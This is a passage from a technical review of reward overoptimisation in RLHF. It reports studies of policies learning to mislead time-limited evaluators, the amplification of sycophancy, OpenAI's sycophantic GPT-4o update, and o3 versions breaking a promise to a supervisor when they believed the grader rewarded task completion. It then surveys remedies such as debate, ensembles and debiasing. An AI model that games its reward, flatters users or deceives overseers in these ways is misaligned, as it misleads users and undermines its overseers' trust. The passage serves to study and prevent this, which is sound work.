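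In programming, the trained policy wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The original policy's wrong program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

The researchers also trained policies on the answer key and the full set of unit tests. Correctness then improved, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the effect, not reinforcement learning in general.

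### Objections and a partial rerun

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identifies serious problems with the reading experiment. The researchers examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage. Each received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. The researchers used GPT-4o to check these extracts, and it classified 86–88% as lacking enough information to answer the question.

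A policy in this position can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

A rerun of the experiment with the general reward model gave both the reward model and the policy the full passage. It also used a newer language model, which reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. Another run kept the other changes but went back to giving the policy shortened passages and the reward model none, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

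Chandna and colleagues' LessWrong version of the critique includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many developers lack the computing power to avoid cutting long texts. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, to imitate people with no time to check a long article. The critics answer that the original paper mentions neither decision. The imitation is also imperfect, because the evaluators in the experiment had the passage, though not enough time to read it all.

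The rerun seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training on human preferences produced the misleading answers. The human results still show how easily a policy rewarded only for plausible arguments can mislead people. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three combinations of task and reward. They also found cut-off text in about a third of the programming prompts, and a limit on program length that may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun the programming experiment, so it is unclear how much these problems mattered. The reward in that experiment also came from an incomplete set of tests, not a model of human preferences.

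Together, the experiments suggest that much depends on whether the reward model has access to the relevant evidence. When it had the full passage, giving the right answer was an effective way to earn reward. This access varies across open-ended tasks, since a reward model can compare a summary with the original article but cannot examine a patient who asks about back pain.

### From rater bias to a sycophantic policy

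Sycophancy can be traced through training, from the raters' choices to the reward and then to the policy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for it in preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities (cited in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026).

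Such a preference does not guarantee a more sycophantic policy, because raters may value accuracy more. Shapira and colleagues derive the exact condition for the optimal policy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for a response that endorses it and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z(x)

where r is the reward, Cov is the covariance across the base policy's responses and Z(x) is the sum that makes the optimal policy's probabilities add up to 1. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(r / β) than corrections do.

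Suppose 30% of the base policy's responses agree with the user, and the reward model gives 1 point for agreement and 0 for correction. With β = 1, optimisation multiplies the weight of each agreeing response by e, or 2.72, and leaves corrections unchanged. The new rate of agreement is

0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 54%

With β = 1/3, the factor is e³, or about 20, and agreement rises to 90%. The reward model and the base policy are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from stronger optimisation.

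Shapira and colleagues note that the change also depends on how divided the base policy is. They say amplification effectively disappears when the base policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. This holds only for weak optimisation. If agreement starts at 1% in the example, it stays below 3% with β = 1 but rises to 17% with β = 1/3 and to more than 99% with β = 0.1.

Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule, but it depends on the rank of a response's reward instead of its size. If 30% of responses initially agree with the user and every agreeing response scores higher than every correction, the highest-scoring of four responses will agree with the user 76% of the time.

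### How raters' choices tilt the reward

When raters compare a response that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user, their choices determine which kind gets the higher average reward. If those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data, the average reward for agreeing responses minus the average reward for corrections equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, very negative near 0% and very positive near 100%.

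Rare but decisive losses can therefore outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something so obviously dangerous that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing response in 54% of comparisons, yet agreeing responses have an average reward 0.09 points lower than corrections.

Even with this lower average reward, agreement can become more common during training, because the policy can drop the dangerous response and give the other nine more often. If agreement starts at 30%, it rises to 37% with β = 1 and to 96% with β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues point out that the average reward predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. Under stronger optimisation, the outcome depends on the highest-scoring responses of each kind. A developer who checks only whether corrections score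 higher on average could miss the rise in agreement.

Raters might favour agreement for at least two reasons. They may find a supportive reply kinder, even if they do not share the user's belief, or they may hold the same false belief and choose the response that matches it. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on such judgements produces more sycophantic policies than training on judgements by independent raters. They did not test this, but the *Science* study of sycophantic advice makes it plausible, because participants gave higher ratings to a model that took their side in their own conflicts.

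### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure how often reward models favor endorsing a mistake over correcting it, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with known answers. They added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake had a higher average score. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

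They then applied best-of-n sampling to responses from another model. Sycophancy increased with n on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This agrees with the theory but is not a very demanding test, because selecting by reward should favour whichever kind of response scores higher. It is more informative that the reward favoured sycophantic responses on such a large share of simple factual questions.

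On most prompts the reward favoured correction, so optimisation should make the policy less sycophantic there. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the balance between these prompts and those where the reward favoured sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues report that a model was more sycophantic after training with PPO than before reinforcement learning, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

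Like other tests against an answer key, the experiment cannot show whether the bias came from the raters or from the reward models' own errors. Finding out would require new human comparisons of the same responses.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. To keep the rate of agreement from rising above the base policy's, the penalty for each prompt has to be

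λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) over the base policy's agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, agreement would not rise anyway and the penalty is zero.

In the example with 1 point for agreement and 0 for correction, λ is 1 for every β. The penalty cancels the advantage of agreeing, so the rate of agreement stays at 30%. It does not fall to zero, because the penalty only prevents training from making the policy more sycophantic than it was.

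Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that do not increase agreement, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy the developer would otherwise have obtained. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a version with a single λ for all prompts, which prevents an increase in agreement on average but not necessarily on each prompt.

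They did not train a policy with the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It is still unknown whether the theoretically smallest correction preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

The penalty is harder to use on open-ended tasks because it requires judging both whether the response agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Agreement can be hard to detect when a user only hints at an opinion or a reply accepts it without saying so, and a policy could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. A developer can safely penalise agreement with a user who believes that the Sun orbits the Earth, but may have no way to know whether a user was right to stop speaking to his brother. Penalising agreement in every such case would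 teach the policy to contradict users who are right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

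OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The second, published on 2 May, was more specific. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, changes to the model's memory and more recent data. In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI gave its early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

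One of the changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that the company also said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a second reward can push a policy towards flattery even when the main reward favours correction. Suppose the main reward scores correcting a user's mistake 0.5 points above agreeing with it, while a reward based on user feedback scores agreement 1 point above correction. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, correction scores 0.2 points higher overall. If its weight falls to 60%, agreement scores 0.1 points higher, so optimisation now favours agreement even though neither reward has changed. These numbers are illustrative, but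 the same reversal could happen with any two rewards that rank correction and flattery in opposite orders.

DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model before release, did not detect the new model's sycophancy. Testers had instructions to check tone and style but none about sycophancy, though some still felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a model and compare their reactions. Users reacted well to the new version, and OpenAI released it.

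The A/B tests and the new reward both relied on users' immediate reactions, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both. Experienced testers' informal impressions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", gave a better warning than the favourable numbers.

OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. It also said it was working on structural changes to its training process and on ways for users to personalise the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

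The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, because the people pressing the buttons had usually written the prompts themselves. But it is weak evidence, since OpenAI had changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of their effects. Chandna and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from the reading experiment about training on hired raters' judgements, but they accept that optimising for users' feedback has created incentives to mislead in real products.

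### Policies that reason about the grader

Some policies seem to pursue a high score more directly, by working out what the process that scores them will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the paper's term for the scoring process, which could be a program, a reward model or a monitor.

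Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and company leaders who value honesty. For the other, the two preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave the models a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the task.

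A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards task completion, but only 9% if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Whether the late version kept its promise therefore depended much more on which grader the documents had described.

Sycophancy does not require a belief about what the grader rewards. Training may make agreement a habit, and the habit could persist even if the policy learned that its grader rewards corrections. A reward-seeking policy would instead start correcting people. It might also ignore what the user wants, as one version of o3 did when the user asked for an odd number but accompanying text indicated that the grader rewarded even ones.

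Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to please either users or graders. On short programming problems, it identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of programming tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the training had not fully replaced its earlier behaviour. Sensitivity to the grader also increased more clearly on some tasks than on others during o3's training. These results concern programming and similar agentic tasks, so they do not show how often a chatbot trained on human preferences would behave this way.

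### Helping raters see more

The usual response to rater error is to help raters judge better. Developers can give them more time and better evidence. They can also have language models point out possible errors, write tests for programs, break a task into smaller parts or debate the answer in front of the rater.

Time matters for tasks like the reading test. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit, and the test combined three to five of their verdicts for each question. With more time, the evaluators would probably have caught many of the policy's mistakes.

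Careful judgements may be worth their higher cost. If each comparison takes five times as long, the same budget buys a fifth as many. Under the square-root-of-a-logarithm law for preference data, cutting 100,000 comparisons to 20,000 would reduce the achievable gain by only about 7%. A modest reduction in rater error could easily make up for that.

Extra time helps raters much less when they lack the evidence. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from people with no time limit, yet training against it increased the approval of wrong answers as much as training against the general one did. Neither those people nor the reward model had access to the whole story, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time. Chandna and colleagues' 2026 rerun gives clearer support for supplying the evidence, since accuracy improved greatly once the reward model was given the passage.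 But it tested a reward model, not human raters.

Debate is meant to help raters who cannot examine all the evidence themselves. Two language models argue for different answers, and each is more likely to win if it exposes the other's false claims. A rater who would otherwise believe an invented quotation may reject it once the opposing model points out that it does not appear in the source passage.

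Experiments with debate on reading comprehension questions have given mixed results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that a short debate did not help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported more favourable results. Whether debate works may therefore depend on details such as its length and the debaters' skill.

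Critiques are a simpler form of assistance, in which a single model lists possible faults for the rater to check. If raters would approve 40% of wrong answers and a critic reveals the fault in half of those, the rate falls to 20%. But a policy trained on these raters' choices will be rewarded for errors that both they and the critic miss, and the rate can rise again if such errors are common enough for training to find them. Developers should therefore test assistance on answers from a policy trained against the assisted raters, as well as on ordinary mistakes.

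Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most research on assisting raters had not tested that assistance on subtle, misleading errors. Their own test of an automatic detector shows why such testing matters. The detector used a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to identify wrong programs. It scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, where guessing would score 50%. But it did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning.

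This kind of assistance is also better suited to factual errors than to flattery. If a critic shows a rater that a quotation is false, the rater has a good reason to change her mind. If a reply supports a user's decision to cut off his brother, the critic can point out that it ignores the brother's side, but the rater may still think the user needs support. In such cases a developer can at least ask someone other than the user to judge the reply, and ask the user again some weeks later whether the advice helped.

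## Repairing the reward model and limiting the optimisation

Even good judgements can produce a bad policy if the reward model generalises incorrectly from them, or if the policy starts producing responses unlike any that raters saw. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it penalises good and bad changes alike. Developers who want to keep learning from preferences can use more selective remedies, each suited to a particular kind of error.

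| Remedy | Error it reduces | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring cautiously with several reward models | Chance errors and extrapolation | The reward models disagree where they are wrong |
| Collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses | Extrapolation | Raters notice the policy's new faults |
| Debiasing | Shortcuts, and rater biases the developer knows about | The developer can name the misleading feature and remove it without losing useful information |
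| Scoring several dimensions of preference separately | One quality crowding out the rest | The dimensions cover what matters |

None of these corrects a mistake that every rater makes and no developer has noticed.

### Ensembles and cautious scoring

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. If they disagree about a response, at least one must be wrong, so the developer has a reason to distrust a high score.

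*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores. The developer can use the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose five reward models all give response A 1 point, while four of them give response B 0.5 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 5. B has the higher mean, 1.4 against 1, so averaging picks the wrong response. Using the lowest score picks A, by 1 to 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty also picks A, because it cuts B's score to −0.22 and leaves A's at 1.

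Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula:

cautious reward = −β · log(average of exp(−r / β))

The average is over the reward models' scores, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and as β approaches zero it gives the lowest score. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus variance/(2β). A developer who optimises harder, with a smaller β, should therefore score more cautiously. This approximation can be poor, however. With β = 1, the exact formula gives response B 0.72 points, while the approximation gives −0.22, lower than any of the five reward models' scores.

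Coste and colleagues tested the three rules by repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. Each ensemble contained five proxies, which had 44 million parameters each in most tests. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation entirely. Taking the mean did so only with clean labels. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

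With PPO, cautious scoring reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Random label noise is a favourable test for an ensemble, because it does not push every reward model towards the same mistake. Coste and colleagues trained all five reward models in their ensemble on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. If the data make length look like quality, all five will probably learn to reward length, and their agreement will not be evidence that they are right.

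Averaging helps less when the reward models' errors are more strongly correlated. If k reward models have errors of equal variance, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the variance of their mean error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of a single model. With five models, averaging removes 80% of the variance if the errors are independent, but only 16% if their correlation is 0.8. Cautious scoring does not remove shared errors either, because if every reward model adds a point for a bulleted list, the lowest score includes that point too.

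*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) found that best-of-n sampling gave better responses, as judged by a language model, with an ensemble of reward models than with a single one. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that exploits shared by the ensemble's members in that study, such as writing longer summaries, persisted.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles also take extra memory and computation, and proposes a less demanding measure of uncertainty for a single reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts such a measure from the reward in best-of-n sampling. The measure is meant to be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. The researchers trained it only on school mathematics problems,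 then tested it on harder mathematics and on general reasoning. Penalising unusual responses is a drawback in creative writing, where the best story may be unusual.

Other recent work applies similar caution when training on a fixed set of comparisons. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains an ensemble of policies and uses the lowest of the rewards they imply. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, in reasoning models, conservative training on fixed data, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, can make reward hacking worse once the policy starts training on its own new responses.

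### Comparisons of the current policy's responses

When a policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, the most direct remedy is to have raters judge these new responses. This works because optimisation makes the reward model's worst errors common enough for raters to see.

In the earlier example, optimisation raised the share of responses with invented citations from one in 10,000 to 69%. A reward model learns to penalise invented citations mainly from pairs in which one response has them and the other does not. The share of such pairs rises from one in 5,000 to 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or 43%. A thousand new comparisons would include about 430 such pairs, which would be useful if raters check the citations.

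Sampling new responses does not correct a reward model's errors without new judgements of those responses. PPO and GRPO sample new responses at every step, but the same reward model scores them all. Some variants of direct preference optimisation also refresh their data in rounds. In the versions that Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tested in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, a reward model compares the new responses. This costs far less than asking people, but it repeats the reward model's existing errors.

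Human judgements are slow to collect. If a comparison takes five minutes, 10,000 of them take more than 800 hours. The developer must then refit the reward model and resume training. The new comparisons may also be harder than the original ones, because the responses are more alike.

Each additional round probably helps less than the one before. If the gain from k rounds grows with log k, as Gao and colleagues' formula suggests, going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two, but takes four extra rounds instead of one. A developer might do better to collect comparisons when there are signs of trouble, such as a proxy reward that rises while people's ratings of sampled responses stay flat.

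### Removing a known bias

To debias a reward model, developers start with a feature they suspect of misleading it, such as length, bold text or agreement with the user. They can then correct for that feature in the training data, the training objective, the reward model's internal computation or its final score. The penalty for agreeing with a false belief is one example of debiasing.

**Changing the data.** Developers can add counterfactual training pairs, which vary a feature such as length while holding quality fixed, or vary quality while holding the feature fixed. For example, a developer can pad a good answer with repetition and label the original as better, then add pairs of equal length in which one answer contains an error. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Kim, Oh and Lee added counterfactual pairs and then trained a policy with PPO. The policy's length-controlled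 win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, rose from 19% to 37%. But the researchers had tested their reward model only on pairs where the shorter response was better, so they could not have detected whether it had overcorrected and become biased towards short responses.

Balancing the data by length can remove too much. When Singhal and colleagues did this in 2024, one reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of what the model had learned from that dataset was evidently a preference for length.

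Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a term to the reward model's loss. A small second network learns to predict an unwanted feature, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal representation of the pair. The reward model learns to predict raters' choices while making that feature harder for the second network to predict. The two networks train alternately, so that the second adjusts as the reward model's representations change.

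The added term estimates mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence, while correlation measures only linear dependence. Suppose a reward model prefers medium-length answers to both short and long ones. Its scores may not correlate with length even though length affects them, and mutual information would detect that dependence. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier debiasing methods for length, format and sycophancy. The developer still has to label the feature, and if careful raters prefer longer answers for their content, hiding length may also hide some of that content.

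**Changing the internal computation.** *One Bias After Another* proposes a method that removes a direction from the reward model's final internal state, which is a long list of numbers. To find the direction for length, the developer averages the states for long responses and for short responses to the same prompts, then takes the difference between the two averages. The developer subtracts the part of the state that lies along this direction before the reward model computes a score.

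Shinoda and colleagues instead look for individual neurons whose activity tracks one of five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. They fix these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. In the example about autumn leaves, this put the true explanation ahead of the false one by only 0.06 points, which corresponds to a prediction that raters would choose the true one 51.6% of the time.

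A length penalty changes the score by subtracting a fixed amount for each character or token. Length calibration instead estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts that. Shinoda and colleagues compared both with their own method on RM-Bench, using the reward model FsfairX.

| Method | Accuracy when the better response is more elaborate | Accuracy when the better response is plainer | Overall accuracy |
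|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixing neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration reversed the bias without changing overall accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the last column would have missed the reversal. Shinoda and colleagues' own method, which they emphasise avoids such trade-offs, hardly changed the results with this reward model. It helped slightly more with a smaller one, raising accuracy on the plainer responses from 45.7% to 47.6%.

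Lamparth and colleagues tested length calibration and direction removal on five reward models, each picking the best of 64 responses to a prompt. Calibration cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled responses to different prompts. But best-of-n sampling compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In length-controlled comparisons judged by a language model, calibration improved the choices of two reward models, worsened those of two and made little difference for one. Direction removal improved the choices of four reward models and worsened those of the other. Several of the researchers had helped to develop direction removal.

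### When correcting one bias creates another problem

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can lead a policy to exploit another. They call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response. They trained four policies at each of three values of λ.

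| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. Accuracy held steady on MMLU's multiple-choice questions but fell sharply on TriviaQA, where the policy must answer factual questions in its own words. The policy also stated how likely each TriviaQA answer was to be right, and this confidence rose while accuracy fell. Training without the penalty caused neither the drop in accuracy nor the rise in confidence, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain them.

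The gap between average confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA grew by 19 points between λ = 0 and λ = 8, and 15 of those points came from a fall in accuracy. The researchers describe this result as a shift from length to overconfidence. They argue that a length penalty discourages the extra words people use to express doubt, while reward models already favour confident answers. They did not test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. Shorter responses may also have left the policy less room to work out an answer.

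At λ = 8, the penalty was also strong enough to override large differences in quality. An extra 100 tokens lowers the score by 8 points, and under the Bradley-Terry model a gap that large means raters would prefer the higher-scoring response more than 99.9% of the time. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to establish clearly with four policies. Even at λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy was still wide, from 29% to 52%.

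### Why a fixed test set cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a repair that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set. Whether the repair removes or replaces the bias also depends on which responses the policy can produce.

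A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose length, confidence and accuracy each vary normally across the base policy's responses, with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds the three together, although only accuracy matters, and the developer removes length from the sum. Under the optimal policy, this changes

- average confidence by −(correlation of length with confidence) / β
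- average accuracy by −(correlation of length with accuracy) / β

The effect of removing the reward for length depends on how length correlates with confidence and accuracy across the base policy's responses. If longer responses are less confident and more accurate, the repair makes the trained policy more confident and less accurate. The repair improves accuracy if longer responses are less accurate. A test set written by other models contains neither correlation, so the repaired reward model's test results are the same in both cases.

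The example also suggests caution about assuming that optimisation pressure removed from one feature must move to another. If length were unrelated to confidence and accuracy, removing it would affect neither. Whether the pressure moves depends on how features are connected in a particular policy's responses, so the result of one experiment may not hold for another policy.

The proof has a partial exception. If the test responses come from the base policy, the developer can weight each one by exp(reward / β) to estimate what the optimal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy favours responses that the base policy rarely produces, which is also when overoptimisation is most likely.

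### How general bias substitution is

The training experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single language model graded the TriviaQA answers. As further evidence, Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Miao and colleagues applied a similar length penalty to three other models. Those models' responses still got worse late in training, as the models became too quick to refuse requests. Miao and colleagues did not measure refusals in models trained without the penalty, so their study does not show that the penalty caused the refusals.

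Penalising length might encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit users whom the community had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the user's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. But in the training experiment, the share of correct answers that the policy abandoned when a user challenged them did not change significantly. Abandoning a correct answer is a different behaviour from endorsing bad conduct, so penalising length might still encourage endorsement, but the association in the Reddit data was not enough to predict the effect of training.

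The researchers also surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. In five, performance fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the researchers' own tests. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a replacement bias. The remaining 13 did not isolate the method's effect on a trained policy's performance. Because the relevant measurements are missing, the survey does not show that the methods failed, and some of the 12 may have improved their policies without any side effect.

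Lamparth and colleagues propose that anyone claiming to have removed a bias should:

- optimise against the repaired reward model, by best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and measure the quality of the resulting responses
- measure features that the repair did not target, at least length, confidence and sycophancy
- report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the repair
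- repeat the test with at least two base policies of different origins

The spread of the scores matters because halving every score changes the optimal policy in the same way as doubling β, yet leaves the reward model's accuracy on pairs unchanged. A repair might therefore seem to reduce a bias when it has only weakened optimisation in general. If performance falls, the researchers also suggest applying the repair at partial strength. An improvement at half strength would suggest that the full repair went too far. If performance falls at every strength, the feature may have carried useful information.

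These checks can rule out substitution only among the features someone measures. They also require a good measure of quality, which was available for TriviaQA because its questions have known answers. For a eulogy, the developer would need new human judgements or another proxy.

### Training on several dimensions of preference

Umer and colleagues replace the single reward with comparisons along several dimensions. Their method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), is meant to prevent a policy from exploiting one feature, even if nobody has identified that feature in advance.

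It uses an existing preference model that represents each response as a point in several planes, one for each dimension. In each plane, the model compares two responses by the angle between them, and a response beats those less than half a turn behind it. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle in which each beats the next, like the brief, warm and thorough replies that no single reward could rank. The model learns its dimensions from ordinary comparisons. When it has three, Umer and colleagues describe them as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

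During training, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt. For each dimension, the algorithm scores each response by how well it does on average against the other seven, then rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It multiplies each dimension's scores by a weight that the preference model assigns for that prompt, then adds up each response's weighted scores to decide which responses to make more probable.

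Suppose verbosity scores have a standard deviation of 10 and accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 1, and one response is 1 standard deviation above average in verbosity but 1.5 below in accuracy. Adding the raw scores puts the response above average overall (10 − 1.5 = 8.5), so training encourages it. After rescaling, equal weights put it below average (1 − 1.5 = −0.5), so training discourages it. Rescaling prevents a dimension from dominating just because its scores vary more, but a dimension with a large enough weight could still dominate. Rescaling also enlarges small differences, so if all eight responses are about equally accurate, noise in the accuracy scores may have a large effect on training.

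A second safeguard monitors how much each dimension contributes to the variation between responses. If these contributions move too far from their initial values, the algorithm reduces the weight of the dimensions whose contributions have grown and strengthens the KL penalty.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way and tested it on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for a policy trained by GRPO with a conventional reward model of the same size. Its responses were also about 15% shorter. GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge, so the win rates do not measure what people prefer.

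The comparison probably overstates the advantage over conventional training, because the GRPO policy had passed its best point when the researchers measured it. Their other tests give better evidence that the design matters. With one dimension instead of three, GPRL's win rate was 44.2%. Rescaling all the dimensions together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about 4 points and made responses longer. Switching off the monitor lowered the win rate by 3.7 points after three passes through the training prompts and by 8.7 after five. Two other training methods used the same kind of preference model but combined its dimensions into one score. They won only about 39% of comparisons, so a richer preference model was not enough by itself.

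Umer and colleagues also prove that GPRL will rank a balanced response above one that exploits a single dimension if the exploit's weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its gain. This condition can fail, and a single reward that already accounts for those losses would also score the balanced response higher. The method does not help with a quality that the preference model has not learned. If raters could not detect invented evidence, for example, the model would not learn from their comparisons to penalise it.

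## Rubrics, AI judges and reference answers in place of preferences

Even a repaired reward model uses raters' choices as the standard. Developers can instead write down what a good answer should contain, ask a language model to judge the answer, or compare it with one they already trust. Unlike a unit test, which checks a program by running it, a written criterion is only as reliable as the person or model that wrote it. An AI judge's verdicts depend on its instructions and its training, which usually included human preferences. Most of these substitutes therefore rely on human judgement made at an earlier stage, not on ground truth.

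### Turning criteria into a reward

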